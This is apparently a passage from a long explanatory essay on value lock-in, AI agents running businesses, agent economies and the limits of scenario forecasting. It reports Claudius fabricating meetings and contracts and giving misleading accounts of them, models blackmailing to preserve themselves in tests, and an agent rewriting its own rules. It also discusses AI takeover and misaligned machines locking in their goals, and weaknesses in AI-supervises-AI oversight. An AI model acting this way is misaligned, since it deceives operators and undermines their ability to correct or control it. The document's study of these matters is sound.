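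Geography could have a similar effect. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first can keep them. A rule of finders keepers would favour whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the rich. Even if the owners traded afterwards, the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one. MacAskill thinks settlement could happen soon after AI starts to speed up research, because sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way would take very little energy compared with the sun's output. But he notes that defenders' advantages have so far always been temporary, as when attackers developed weapons that could defeat castles.

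Private decisions could also add up to lock-in. People who live for thousands of years could keep their wealth and opinions. Parents might choose their children's values, and almost everyone might design AIs to share the moral views of the day. Believers might make their own faith permanent, as some readers of *AI 2040* feared. MacAskill expects social pressure to lead people outside extreme groups to lock in their beliefs too, since they might want to show that they could never hold a view their neighbours find disgusting.

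He also argues that short-lived power could become permanent. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". If it had a 10% chance of losing power in each of these doubling periods, it would have about a 17% chance of lasting 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. If the chance of losing power also halved each time, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. A real government would probably find it difficult to keep doubling its security, since each period could bring new dangers.

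On this view, people may be able to start a lock-in before the technology to complete it exists. MacAskill suggests the founders of the United States may turn out to have done this. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years in modified form, and could last much longer if America wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into its machines. He estimates that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty in how good the future will be (measured as variance), mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen.

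### What might be locked in

The values locked in could be those of a single person. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks people who seize absolute power are unusually likely to be cruel or narcissistic, and a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. But Finnveden and colleagues note that each copy of a human brain would want its own happiness, so the copies might fight one another. A government made up of them would probably be unstable. An AI designed to care only about the original Stalin's wishes would be more dependable.

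The founders of an institution could instead preserve a constitution. An AGI would enforce it, and the institution would regularly reload the AGI's original version to check that later versions had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Even an AGI that kept its goals could have duties that conflict. For example, if it has to stay in power, obey the citizens and leave their beliefs alone, it can't do all three when a new technology leads the citizens to want a different system.

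The lasting values might also be ones that nobody chose. If developers keep building more powerful AI without solving alignment, machines with unintended goals could take control and use the same copying and voting to preserve those goals. They would first have to solve the alignment problem for their own successors, so their values might drift for a while. That drift would help people only if it happened to lead back towards what they care about. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, by contrast, the machines obey and the committee's wishes determine what lasts.

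Finally, people could try to preserve a way of making decisions without fixing the results. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then spends centuries debating what a good future would be before it does anything irreversible. Hanson objects in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* that people would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, possibly forever.

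*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's ability to reason and to improve their morals. This is plausible, because people often discover what is wrong with an idea by trying it. A community that debated family life for 500 years but allowed no new kinds of family would have little new evidence to draw on.

### Preventing drift without fixing mistakes

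Most protections against drift also make mistakes harder to correct. A judge stored in 1700 and later asked about the abolition of slavery might well have reported that later generations had been corrupted. A test that compares new values with old ones can detect a change but can't determine whether it is an improvement. Designing children to agree with their parents has the same drawback, since new generations may be one of the main sources of moral progress.

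Leaving everything open is risky too. Competition could gradually eliminate values that don't help people win, or one group could impose its values on everybody while the others were still debating. People may therefore have to lock in some institutions to stop somebody from locking in everything else, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox".

Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made through a few processes people have endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. It could also become stable gradually, by first preventing only disasters that almost everyone fears and leaving questions about values for later centuries. This is more attractive than fixing a full list of values now. But if a party could create millions of citizens who were certain to support it, elections would no longer correct anything, even if the constitution remained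 intact. The institution's permanent rules would therefore have to cover who may create new minds and what those minds may be designed to believe.

Hanson thinks the guardian is the greater danger. He expects values to converge much faster under a central power that regulates competition than under competition, and he suspects that many people want such a power because they fear their values would lose. A guardian with a narrower task, like Arnold's safeguard against dangerous replicators, would be less frightening, but its founders would still have to ensure it never used its force for anything else.

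## Businesses run by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

The futures described so far depend on machines that can run a business without a person deciding each step. Since 2025, a few companies have tried this with real shops, customers and money. Their AI agents now make many everyday decisions, including whom to hire, but people still own the businesses and cover the losses.

### A shop in Anthropic's office

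In early 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic's own staff. Employees of Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shop. They also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent, because its email tool couldn't send real emails.

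The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold for $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. A drink bought for $2 and priced at $2.50 would sell for about $1.88 after the discount. When someone pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

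On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering products. When staff objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It later explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting that had never taken place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused it.

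Anthropic blamed many of the ordinary business mistakes on poor tools and on Claude's training to be helpful, and thought it could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes the attempt, in which newer models ran the shop, could always see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic made several changes at once, and its staff were growing tired of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

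Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. This is a practical difficulty for plans to have AI systems supervise one another once people can't keep up.

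Both agents were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee warned them. American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. Employees once persuaded it that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and the project's supervisors had to take back control. People still approved every purchase, delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

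### An AI manager with human employees

Andon Labs went on to open shops and cafés in which, Fortune reports, no person is supposed to make decisions. When one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. The café still needs human workers because software can't make coffee. This reverses the arrangement in *R.U.R.*, in which human managers run a factory that sells artificial workers.

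An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, the company's shop in San Francisco. In April 2026, Good Morning America reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, while the rent was around $7,500 a month. These sales would not have covered even a month's rent, although a new shop does have to buy stock before it can sell any. One of the founders said that Luna could do each task separately but perhaps lacked something more strategic.

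In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker after repeated warnings, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that someone had to remind Luna of a policy it had written itself. Stan's headline overstates Luna's authority.

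### Three businesses under Steve-001

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, buys existing businesses and has its software run them. In November 2026, it launched Steve-001, a network of agents that runs three small online businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business's monthly revenue has risen by 127.7%, while another's is still 3% below its level at purchase. The third is too new to assess.

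According to Skyfall AI, Steve maintains a computer program that models how customers, revenue and costs affect one another. Before it buys advertising, for instance, it can estimate how many sales each campaign would bring. It later compares the forecast with the result and corrects the model. Skyfall AI says Steve can also rewrite its own code. During one website update, two agents kept passing the same task back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access it needed. Steve changed its rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes.

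Another program checks each proposed action against the owner's rules. It then allows the action, allows it and tells the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks it. An owner could, for example, allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones.

The 127.7% figure, though impressive, doesn't show that Steve manages better than a person would. Skyfall chose the businesses and supplied the results, and nobody ran an identical business under a human manager for comparison. Steve had run two of the businesses for little more than two months. Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, since a company can spend more on advertising than the resulting sales bring in. The weaker result may be better than it looks, because Skyfall says that business's revenue had been falling for five years before it stabilised.

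People have kept a larger role than Skyfall first intended. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported in July that people would keep only legal duties, such as signing the purchase, setting up bank accounts and filing taxes. By November, a human owner was also setting the goals and approving the most important decisions. Skyfall still aims to reduce that role, and is offering $2 million for five more startups to run "completely autonomously".

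Stanciuc cites an earlier report that any workers in a business Skyfall bought would receive a "generous departure package". This suggests that software could displace workers even if their employer would never choose to replace them, because the business could be sold to a company that would.

### Do agents trade with one another without being told to?

Claudius and Steve had instructions to run a business, whereas *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tested whether agents develop economic relations when nobody gives them an economic strategy. The study ran 24 simulated worlds for up to 25 days each. Each world had six identical agents, based on either GPT or DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of energy and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it used its model. An agent that reached zero was eliminated. Agents could earn energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles,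 and each world offered three a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could send messages, vote and give energy away, but no rule required them to trade, share or keep promises.

In a separate test world without paid work, the agents exchanged 83 messages and transferred nothing. In the twelve worlds of the main comparison, which had paid work, they made 86 transfers, including 18 loans. Two of those worlds had no transfers. Thirty-four of the transfers went to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients survived it.

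All twelve worlds held elections. In six of them, the winner assigned the puzzles. In the other six, a computer assigned them at random and the winner had only a title. Giving the winner control over the work raised inequality by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaders with this control gave themselves more of the work, but work went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest periods an agent went without work were shorter.

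Zhang and Shang also ran four worlds in which running out of energy did no harm. The agents made one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered, so their mutual help depended on needing it. They still competed for control of the work. They made 36 promises of access to puzzles, nine of which the researchers recorded as kept, and traded votes for access five times.

These results show that current models will lend, bargain and campaign without being told to. They don't show that an economy arises from nothing. The models learned from human writing, which is full of loans and elections, and Zhang and Shang supplied the voting system and the means of payment. The comparison without work also rests on a single world.

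The simulated economies couldn't support themselves either. Across the twelve main worlds, the agents earned 944 units, but their daily charges and model use came to roughly 3,800. They ran mostly on the energy they started with, and the average agent lasted 11 days.

### Sealed and open agent economies

Nothing that happened in these simulated worlds could affect anyone's savings. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and other Google DeepMind researchers call an agent economy impermeable if it is sealed off from the human economy like this, and permeable if money, goods and shocks can pass between the two. They also distinguish agent economies that people design from those that emerge without a plan, and think the world is heading for a large, permeable one that nobody designed.

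Crashes in a sealed economy of AI agents don't spread to the human economy, but the agents can't sell anything to people either. Most useful arrangements will therefore be partly open. In Project Vend, for example, the AI agent Claudius sold real goods for real money but had to ask a person before buying anything. Approving purchases takes little staff time when a shop orders a few boxes of drinks a week, but it would take far more at a firm whose agents make thousands of purchases an hour.

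### Could an agent pay its own way?

An agent that earned enough to cover its computing bills could keep running after its operator lost interest. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such a system as one that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources, and plans and acts without continuing human participation. In April 2026, they called this a near-term possibility but identified several remaining problems. Agents had not shown that they could earn a living from realistic work over long periods. Few tests measured both an agent's earnings and its spending. Small early errors still built up over long tasks, and agents that changed their own methods often got worse at tasks they could already do.

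For the first of these gaps, Qu and colleagues relied on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architectural design and 3D modelling. An agent's score is the share of projects in which judges find its work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

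Whether an agent can fund itself depends partly on how often its work succeeds. Suppose a project pays $600 if the client accepts the work, and each attempt costs the agent $50 in computing. At a success rate of 2.5%, the agent would on average earn $15 per attempt and lose $35 after costs. At 41.3%, it would earn about $248 and make a profit of about $198.

In practice the profit would be smaller. Agents in the index receive their projects, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, agree on terms and get paid. Clients would also be slow to return to a supplier whose work fell short nearly 60% of the time. Claudius's worst problems came from customers who talked it into bad deals, which the index doesn't test for. Even so, the score makes the evidence that Qu and colleagues used in April out of date, and earning enough now seems less of an obstacle than handling people and money reliably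 for months.

### Who would own the money?

An agent that made a profit would still need a legal way to keep it, because AIs can't own property today. Skyfall owns whatever Steve earns, and someone harmed by one of Steve's decisions would know to sue Skyfall.

Lawmakers could keep this rule. It works well while each agent has an obvious owner, but it becomes harder to apply if agents copy themselves, work in shifting groups or outlast their operators. *How to Count AIs*, the 2026 defence of corporations run by AI, proposes to deal with this through algorithmic corporations, or "A-corps", which could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in their own names. A customer cheated by an A-corp's agents wouldn't have to work out which copy of which program was responsible, because a court could take the money from the A-corp, which would also give the agents running it something to lose.

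The main objection is that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's right to own property for this reason. An AI with its own legal entity could legally build up capital, hire lobbyists and buy out human firms. *How to Count AIs* relies on voters to keep such firms in check, which may not work in a state that no longer needs its citizens.

How serious the objection is depends largely on who owns the A-corp's shares. If people own them, the profits eventually reach those people, and the A-corp differs little from an ordinary company with AI managers. If nobody owns them, the A-corp can reinvest all its profits forever, like the family that never spends in the example of the three fortunes. A law could require A-corps to have human shareholders and limit how much profit they may retain.

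Refusing to recognise AI-run firms also has a drawback. A registered A-corp has an address, accounts and assets that a government can tax or seize, while an agent that earns money outside the law has no reason to report anything. The case for recognition will be stronger if agents without owners become common. Nearly every agent still has an identifiable owner, so creating A-corps now would give up some human control to solve a problem that has hardly begun.

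### How near is a firm with no human owner?

None of the businesses described here comes close to the kind of firm Stross imagined, which would have nobody at any level who answers for what it does. Anthropic, Andon Labs and Skyfall can each replace the agent or close the business whenever they like. Some existing firms resemble Stross's in a narrow sense. A foundation that nobody owns controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, but people sit on its board and answer for what the foundation does.

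The owners' money also protects the agents from failure. Andon Market would soon have closed if Luna had been trading with its own funds, but it stayed open because its owners were willing to pay for an experiment. Steve-001 is closer to running a business that could survive without such help, but its better result covers only a few months.

Agents already do management work, such as setting prices, choosing suppliers, interviewing applicants and redesigning their own procedures. Owners who approve such decisions without looking closely would soon resemble the shareholders Beren describes, who collect dividends but decide nothing. The legal barrier to a company with no people behind it is firm, but any country that wanted to attract such companies could remove it with a single statute. If that happens, the first one will more likely be an online business like Skyfall's than a shop, which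 needs someone to fill the shelves.

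## What stories and scenarios can and cannot show

AI agents run a few businesses, but nobody has seen an economy that no longer needs people. Nearly everything written about such an economy therefore relies on stories, scenarios or simple models. People use these to show that an outcome is possible, expose hidden assumptions, test a policy, and estimate a probability.

### Four uses of a depicted future

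A story can support the claim that an outcome is possible if every step leading to it could really happen. Alexander's battery company scenario meets this condition fairly well, because each step is an ordinary business decision. *R.U.R.* doesn't, because people in the play stop having children without a convincing explanation.

A single story is often enough to expose an assumption, even if nothing like it ever happens. Williamson's humanoids always protect people from harm, and in doing so they leave Underhill with nothing to do. A reader who assumed that such protection makes machines safe has to ask what "harm" should cover.

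A single story can reveal a weakness in a policy, but it can't show that the policy will work, because the author may have left out whatever would defeat it. It also can't establish how likely an outcome is, since that depends on all the other ways the future could go.

### Fictional evidence

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky noticed that when he brought up advanced AI, people usually mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that this is a mistake even though nobody believes the films are true, because people still treat them as historical evidence, as if building a clever AI had already led to nuclear war.

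Fiction writers choose events to entertain. Yudkowsky cites Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity suddenly dying out, although this may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots. Writers also have to settle on one version of events. A novelist can't say that the hero has a sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%, or admit to not knowing which.

Yudkowsky also objects that starting from a film skips most of the work of thinking about the future. Suppose there are 1,024 possible futures, and each good piece of evidence rules out half of those that remain. It takes eight pieces of evidence to narrow them to four futures. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one of the 1,024 without any of that evidence.

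He admits making the mistake himself. In an argument about brain implants, he defended a character from a Vernor Vinge novel by explaining that the character had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that he was talking about fiction.

The objection applies to invented events, not to reasoning that appears in fiction. Butler's argument that people breed machines by choosing the useful ones would be just as good in an essay. But Gurgeh's victory over the emperor of Azad is invented, so it can't count as evidence.

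### Why added detail is persuasive

Forecasters who write scenarios try to describe what would really happen, so they avoid some of a novelist's distortions. But they still have to add details, which can make a forecast seem more likely than it is.

Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same break in relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although both events can't happen unless the break in relations does.

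The invasion gives a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman think people estimate how likely a break would be after an invasion, then don't lower that estimate enough for the chance that no invasion happens. A motive has a similar effect. Students ranked it as more likely that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than that the suspect had killed an employee at all. An AI scenario that explains why machines would seek power may seem more credible for the same reason.

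Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. At 80% per step, it is about 11%. A reader who finds every step convincing could easily miss that the whole story is more likely to be wrong than right.

This calculation applies to the exact story. The story's ending may be much more likely, because other events could also lead to it. If an outcome can come about in ten independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios makes a chain of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome with many unlikely causes. People may therefore overestimate the probability of a detailed story and underestimate the probability of its ending.

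Critch's several versions of the production web partly address this, since they reach the same ending in different ways. But they all assume that companies that automate slowly lose out to competitors, and if that is false, most of the versions fail.

### Testing a policy with a scenario

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends writing a plausible scenario in which a proposed policy makes the world better. If nobody can write one, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

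One of its examples is retraining. Most workers displaced by earlier machines found new jobs, so governments might plan to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI. The scenario begins when AI can do all office work. The displaced workers move to manual jobs, or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to decide whether there are enough of these jobs, and how long automated researchers will take to build robots that can do the manual ones.

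Suppose an accountant spends two years training as an electrician. If robots can do an electrician's work five years from now, she gets three years of pay from her new skill, but if they need thirty years, retraining was a good idea. The AI Futures Project considers retraining a bad proposal for a world with AGI. This scenario alone doesn't prove that, but it shows that the policy's value depends heavily on how soon capable robots follow capable software.

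The project also suggests asking whether everyone in the scenario is acting in their own interests. A treaty may look stable only because the author forgot that each side would try to cheat. When the project drafted an agreement between the United States and China to pause AI development, it realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. A reader objected that predictions based on national interests are unreliable because some leaders act out of ego or on a whim.

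The AI Futures Project compares scenarios to a construction firm's blueprints, which should be required for a contract but aren't enough to win it. It also accepts that writers may become overconfident about a future they have described in detail, and that a scenario doesn't show which of its claims are confident predictions and which are guesses. Policies therefore have to work in other plausible futures too.

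### How a 2021 story about 2026 turned out

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote the most realistic account of 2022 that he could, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way up to 2026. He wanted to avoid the common practice of choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the results of the predictions with the forecaster who made them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had already corrected some of the dates.

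| Claim | Year in the story | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers this within about a year | 2023 | Largely right |
| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but the US restrictions began in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong, the shortage got worse |
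| AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts | 2025 | Happened in late 2022, but only when opponents didn't know they faced an AI |
| Developers make models work longer on an answer instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Largely right |
| Researchers tempt AIs to betray people and get confusing results | 2025 | Right |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right |
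| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Too low, Kokotajlo now says billions |
| AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate territories | 2026 | Mostly wrong |

Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. He judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. The share that was completely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Technical claims were generally more accurate than claims about society.

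These grades are rough, since Spicer spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. He counts the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive, but Collier says some bigger ones did appear. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 2. Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier study, but his predictions were for an average of 36 years ahead.

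Kokotajlo was sometimes right for the wrong reason. For example, he expected useful agents to come from training language models on games, whereas companies trained them on mathematics, programming and web research. A correct prediction therefore doesn't confirm the causes the story gave for it. This matters for accounts of displacement because a remedy has to interrupt the actual causes.

The record also fits the conjunction effect. If 35 independent claims each had a 90% chance of being right, about 31 or 32 would be right on average, but the chance that all of them were right would be only 2.5%. A scenario can therefore contain many useful predictions even if it is wrong as a whole.

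Someone who remembers only the most successful of many old scenarios will overrate the method. Kokotajlo's later scenario, *AI 2027*, partly avoids this problem because people were watching it from the start. It did fairly well when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025. Both scenarios therefore give some reason to trust his view of how technology will develop over the next few years.

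Kokotajlo's successful predictions all concern the period before anyone loses control, so they give much less reason to trust his view of what happens to human power. He later explained that in his unfinished draft of the next chapter, AI takes over in 2027, and he suspected that many readers who found the published years plausible hadn't noticed where the story was heading.

### Five British scenarios for 2030

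A government that plans for only one story may be unprepared for the others. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) offers five narratives built from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who can develop and use it, whether it is secure, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how well countries cooperate.

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. They gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed those that made little sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative. The 2026 version treats displacement separately from adoption, because widespread use of AI may or may not lead to job losses.

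| Narrative | AI in 2030 | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Some sectors and roles lose jobs |
| Open Frontier | Beats people at a minority of mental tasks | Considerable job losses |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Many new roles, and people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Widespread job losses, while profits largely go abroad |
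| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all mental tasks | Widespread job losses, along with severe risks from misaligned systems |

This set would improve the test of retraining. A programme might work well in Augmented Growth, where employers need people for new roles, and largely fail in Transformation Economy. The two futures have equally capable AI, so a minister who tracked only AI's capabilities wouldn't know which was coming.

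The Government Office for Science assumes in its scenarios that the British government makes no policy response, so that officials can add a policy and see what it would change. This is sensible for testing policies, but it makes the scenarios less realistic, since a government facing mass unemployment would almost certainly respond.

The project did not set out to estimate how likely each of the five narratives is, so there is no basis for giving each a 20% chance. The office now rates each uncertainty on a five-point scale. Six such scales allow 15,625 combinations, though many would be incoherent, and five narratives can represent only a few of them. The office also expects the real future to mix elements of several narratives, which is probably true but makes the set very hard to prove wrong. Kokotajlo's single story covers fewer possibilities, but readers could check it year by year.

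### From 2030 to later centuries

None of the British narratives goes beyond 2030, and a few years is too short to show which values will last. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources in 2026. One values growth slightly more, so its resources grow by 6% a year and the other's by 5%. By 2030 the first group is only about 4% richer, which hardly anyone would notice. After 300 years at these rates it is about 17 times as rich, and after a thousand years about 13,000 times as rich. If resources bring influence, a tiny difference in 2030 could eventually determine whose values matter.

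Even that calculation assumes that the groups' values and growth rates stay the same for centuries. People might change their minds, redistribute the wealth or fight a war. Forecasters can learn from mistakes in five-year forecasts, as Kokotajlo did, but nobody alive today will be able to check a forecast about the year 2500.

A short scenario would reveal more about the distant future if lock-in happened during the period it covers. If one group gained permanent control in 2029, that group's identity would matter more than almost anything that happened later. A scenario could describe how the group gained control, but readers would need separate arguments, such as those in *AGI and Lock-in*, to judge whether that control could last.

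### Stories that change the future they describe

A story may also affect the events it describes, as the Citrini memo possibly did when share prices fell. Charles Stross thinks science fiction has been a bad influence on the technology industry. His *Scientific American* article, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...*, argues that rich men have mistaken "cautionary tales and entertainments for a road map". One of his examples is Mark Zuckerberg, who spent $10 billion building the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*.

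Stross also says that novelists are poor guides because they write to earn a living and recycle older stories, so any foresight is a coincidence. He told AFP that in *Accelerando* he was trying to "bottle up all the future shock" he felt as an overworked programmer. His account is a reason not to read the novel as a forecast, but Arnold's argument about competition doesn't depend on why Stross wrote it.

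Readers sometimes take warnings as advice. Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* describes how Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of bond trading, and fans then asked him how to get into the business. Zuckerberg may likewise have taken the name and idea of the Metaverse from Stephenson, but a company also needs a commercial reason to spend $10 billion.

Stories can influence AI systems more directly, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text. In 2025, Anthropic tested leading models in invented situations that threatened their goals or continued existence, and some resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials (Nolan, 2025). Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic now blames the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, and says its later models never blackmail anyone in the tests.

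Anthropic reduced such behaviour by training Claude on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, and on documents about its constitution, the principles Anthropic has written for it. This doesn't prove that sinister stories caused the problem, because training can correct a behaviour without reversing its cause. Anthropic also cut the rate of this behaviour to zero with a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas, so text about well-behaved AIs isn't the only remedy.

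A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Adding documents about AIs misbehaving made the models noticeably more likely to misbehave in tests, while adding documents about AIs behaving well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training of the kind used to turn a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

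The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by current standards. Tice and colleagues also used artificial documents in amounts they chose, so the experiment doesn't show how much *R.U.R.* or *The Terminator* has affected any commercial system. If larger models respond similarly, even a well-argued warning about dangerous machines could make models trained on it slightly more dangerous. Developers could counter this by adding more text about well-behaved AIs or leaving the warnings out of the training data, so writers have no strong reason to stop publishing them.
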